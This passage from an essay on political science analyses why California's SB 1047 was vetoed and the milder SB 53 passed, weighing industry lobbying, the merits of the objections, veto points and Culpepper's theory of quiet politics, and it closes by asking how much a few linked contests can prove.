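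Making the duties lighter does not extend them to small models that may be dangerous. A cheap, specialised model that could help someone make a toxin would fall outside both laws, although Newsom had warned that overlooking such models could give the public false confidence. In *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, Lovely asked whether that reasoning meant regulating neither large models nor small ones.

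SB 53 widened the gap in one respect by adding a revenue test that exempts smaller companies from most duties, however powerful their models are. Newsom's office presented the law as a set of guardrails on frontier AI, a description that does little to discourage overconfidence. This weakens the argument he could make that a modest transparency law promises less than SB 1047 did and so misleads people less.

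His complaint that SB 1047 ignored how people used a model also applies to SB 53, whose main duties do not depend on use either. Transformer wrote that the new bill answered a major criticism by regulating companies instead of models, but a company is still covered only if it trains a model above the threshold.

The two decisions are most consistent if Newsom mainly objected to how heavy the duties were. He complained of "stringent standards" in 2024, so he did not invent this objection later. He had also asked for more evidence, and by September 2025 he had his experts' report and a bill designed to produce more evidence. That position is respectable, but it means the size threshold did not decide the matter.

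The companies had objected to SB 1047's testing duties but, as The Markup found, said little about whistleblowers. SB 53 dropped the testing duties and kept some protection for whistleblowers, so it is also close to the companies' position. A governor would have signed a bill like that whether lobbyists had persuaded him or he had independently agreed with them.

The removal of the audits helps a little more in choosing between the two explanations, and it favours industry pressure over the merits. Newsom's own experts favoured independent assessment, yet the August 2025 amendments removed audits that would not have begun until 2030. There may have been a good reason for this, but it did not come from the experts' report, and business groups had opposed the stricter bill.

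The merits account better explains the loss of the ban on releasing dangerous models. New York's legislature wrote a similar ban, and Hochul removed it too. If existing tests could not reliably identify an unreasonable risk, two governors might have independently decided against such a ban.

### Many places to lose

If policy change is usually hard to achieve, that explains much of the record. Of the 98 federal issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed, 68 had no policy change after two years and 58 had none after four. Most of the issues existed before the study began and continued after it ended. By that standard, the California AI safety campaign did better than most, since it lost in 2024 but won a weaker law in 2025.

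This account also explains why the companies failed to win pre-emption in Washington, which the money account cannot. There they were trying to change the law, and the advantage went to whichever side was defending existing law.

The number of stages a bill must pass does less to explain where SB 1047 failed. If bills have a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent stages, only about 6% of failures will happen at the last one. SB 1047 passed nine stages and failed at the tenth, the governor's desk. Real stages are not independent, and one bill is little evidence, but the result suggests that this bill was much more likely to fail there than in an average committee.

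The number of veto points also cannot explain which provisions disappeared. Whistleblower protection and the Frontier Model Division both faced a long process, but only whistleblower protection reached the governor in 2024. Explaining that difference requires knowing who objected and how much the bill's author needed their support.

Baumgartner and colleagues also found that when federal policy changed, it usually changed a lot. After four years, 27 of the 98 issues had seen significant change and only 13 had seen modest change. SB 53 and the RAISE Act look more like modest changes. One reason may be that both governors could use a veto to get a milder bill, whereas in many federal fights the only choice was between a major change and none.

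### Support without attention

Business gets its way most easily when the public is not watching. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) tested this idea by comparing how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulated hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. The rules could lead to mass layoffs, but voters seldom paid attention to them, and parties and legislatures largely stayed out. Organised managers shaped the rules through their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to them, which Culpepper considered more important than campaign donations.

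Culpepper's main finding is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." If the same holds for AI, companies should win most in private negotiations over technical text and least in public fights that voters understand. The amendments to SB 53 and the talks over the RAISE Act fit the first prediction. The Senate's 99–1 vote against the ban on state AI laws fits the second, since the ban threatened child safety laws that many parents already cared about.

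The veto is an awkward case for Culpepper's explanation, because newspapers around the world covered it and film stars campaigned for the bill. Culpepper could answer that press coverage is not the same as public concern. Most Californians supported the bill when asked but did not treat it as a priority. By that measure, the fight drew little concern beyond people who follow technology.

This defence makes the theory harder to test. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, the introduction to a collection of articles on Culpepper's idea, argues that people construct salience and that it is not a fixed property of an issue. That is plausible, since a campaign or an accident can draw attention to an issue. But if researchers judge salience only after they know who won, they can explain any industry victory by saying that too few people cared.

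In their federal study, Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no correlation between an issue's salience and whether policy changed (0.04 after two years and 0.11 after four). This finding is of limited use here because they measured attention from the media and government, and counted policy changes whether business wanted or opposed them. Their result does not refute Culpepper's, but it suggests that publicity alone seldom gets a law passed.

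Arthur Denzau and Michael Munger's *Legislators and Interest Groups* (1986) offers a more hopeful theory, in which people who never organise can still be represented. In their model, a legislator wants both votes and campaign money. An interest group offers money for help with a policy, and the legislator's price depends partly on how many votes the legislator would lose at home by helping.

Suppose, using invented figures, that every $20 of advertising wins a legislator one vote. If helping an industry would lose one legislator 200 votes and another 4,000, the first needs $4,000 to win those votes back and the second needs $80,000. The industry will go to the first. Voters in the second legislator's district have some protection even though none of them has hired a lobbyist or joined a campaign, because their legislator is afraid of losing their votes.

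That protection depends on voters noticing. It was weak in Newsom's case because he was in his second and last permitted term as governor, though he might one day need Californians' votes for another office. A politician in that position has good reason to veto an expensive bill, promise a better one and then sign something milder. Newsom did all three within a year, and no other account predicts that sequence as well.

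This explanation does not account for the audit laws of 2026. Concern about AI had grown greatly by then, and a real accident had just made the news, yet California still left audits of frontier developers voluntary. This may be because the two bills were already far advanced when the break-ins became public. Technical rules about auditors may also get little public attention even when AI itself gets a lot. *Quiet politics in tumultuous times*, which looks back at Culpepper's book after a decade of populist politics, concludes that low-salience lobbying "seems alive and well".

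Companies might also shape what people think is in their interest. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looked for this influence in six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony in total. It coded the transcripts for shared beliefs about technological progress and for the industry's ideas of the public interest. This method can show which ideas dominated a hearing, but not whether they changed a law. If companies do have this influence, studies that compare policy with opinion polls will miss part of it, because it will already have shaped the opinions being polled.

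### How little a few linked contests can prove

Weak public attention combined with a powerful governor at the end of the process fits more of the record than any single explanation. It accounts for the bills passing easily in the legislature, the veto of SB 1047, the milder law that followed and the rewriting of the RAISE Act. The merits of the objections probably contributed too, especially to the loss of the ban on releases. Money alone fits the record worst, though it paid for the lobbyists who were present when the details changed.

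Which explanation fits best is a judgement, and several could be true at once. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is only weak evidence that he gave in to industry, because a governor who judged the bill on its merits would often have vetoed it too. Suppose, with invented odds, that a governor who gives in to industry would veto a bill like SB 1047 90% of the time, and one who judges bills on their merits would veto it 60% of the time. Someone who thought the two types equally likely before the veto should then raise their estimate that Newsom gave in from 50% to 60%.

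The other contests provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the six were closely connected. Newsom decided three of them. Wiener wrote SB 53 in response to the veto, Hochul took much of her text from SB 53, and the push for pre-emption was partly a reaction to what states like California were doing. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, most of the later contests would have gone differently or not happened.

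SB 1047 is also an unusual bill to learn from, because it drew in Elon Musk, Nancy Pelosi and Hollywood. Much writing about lobbying relies on "captivating examples" like this that are not typical, which is why Baumgartner and colleagues chose their issues at random. The same companies may have won or lost dozens of obscure provisions that nobody has written about.

Records of whom the governor's office met in September 2024, and what they asked for, would help to show whether lobbyists' access influenced Newsom or he already agreed with them. Comparing many technology bills that reached him, similar in cost and subject but with different levels of industry opposition, would show whether that opposition made a veto more likely. Researchers could also test Culpepper's theory more fairly by measuring how much voters care about each bill before its outcome is known.
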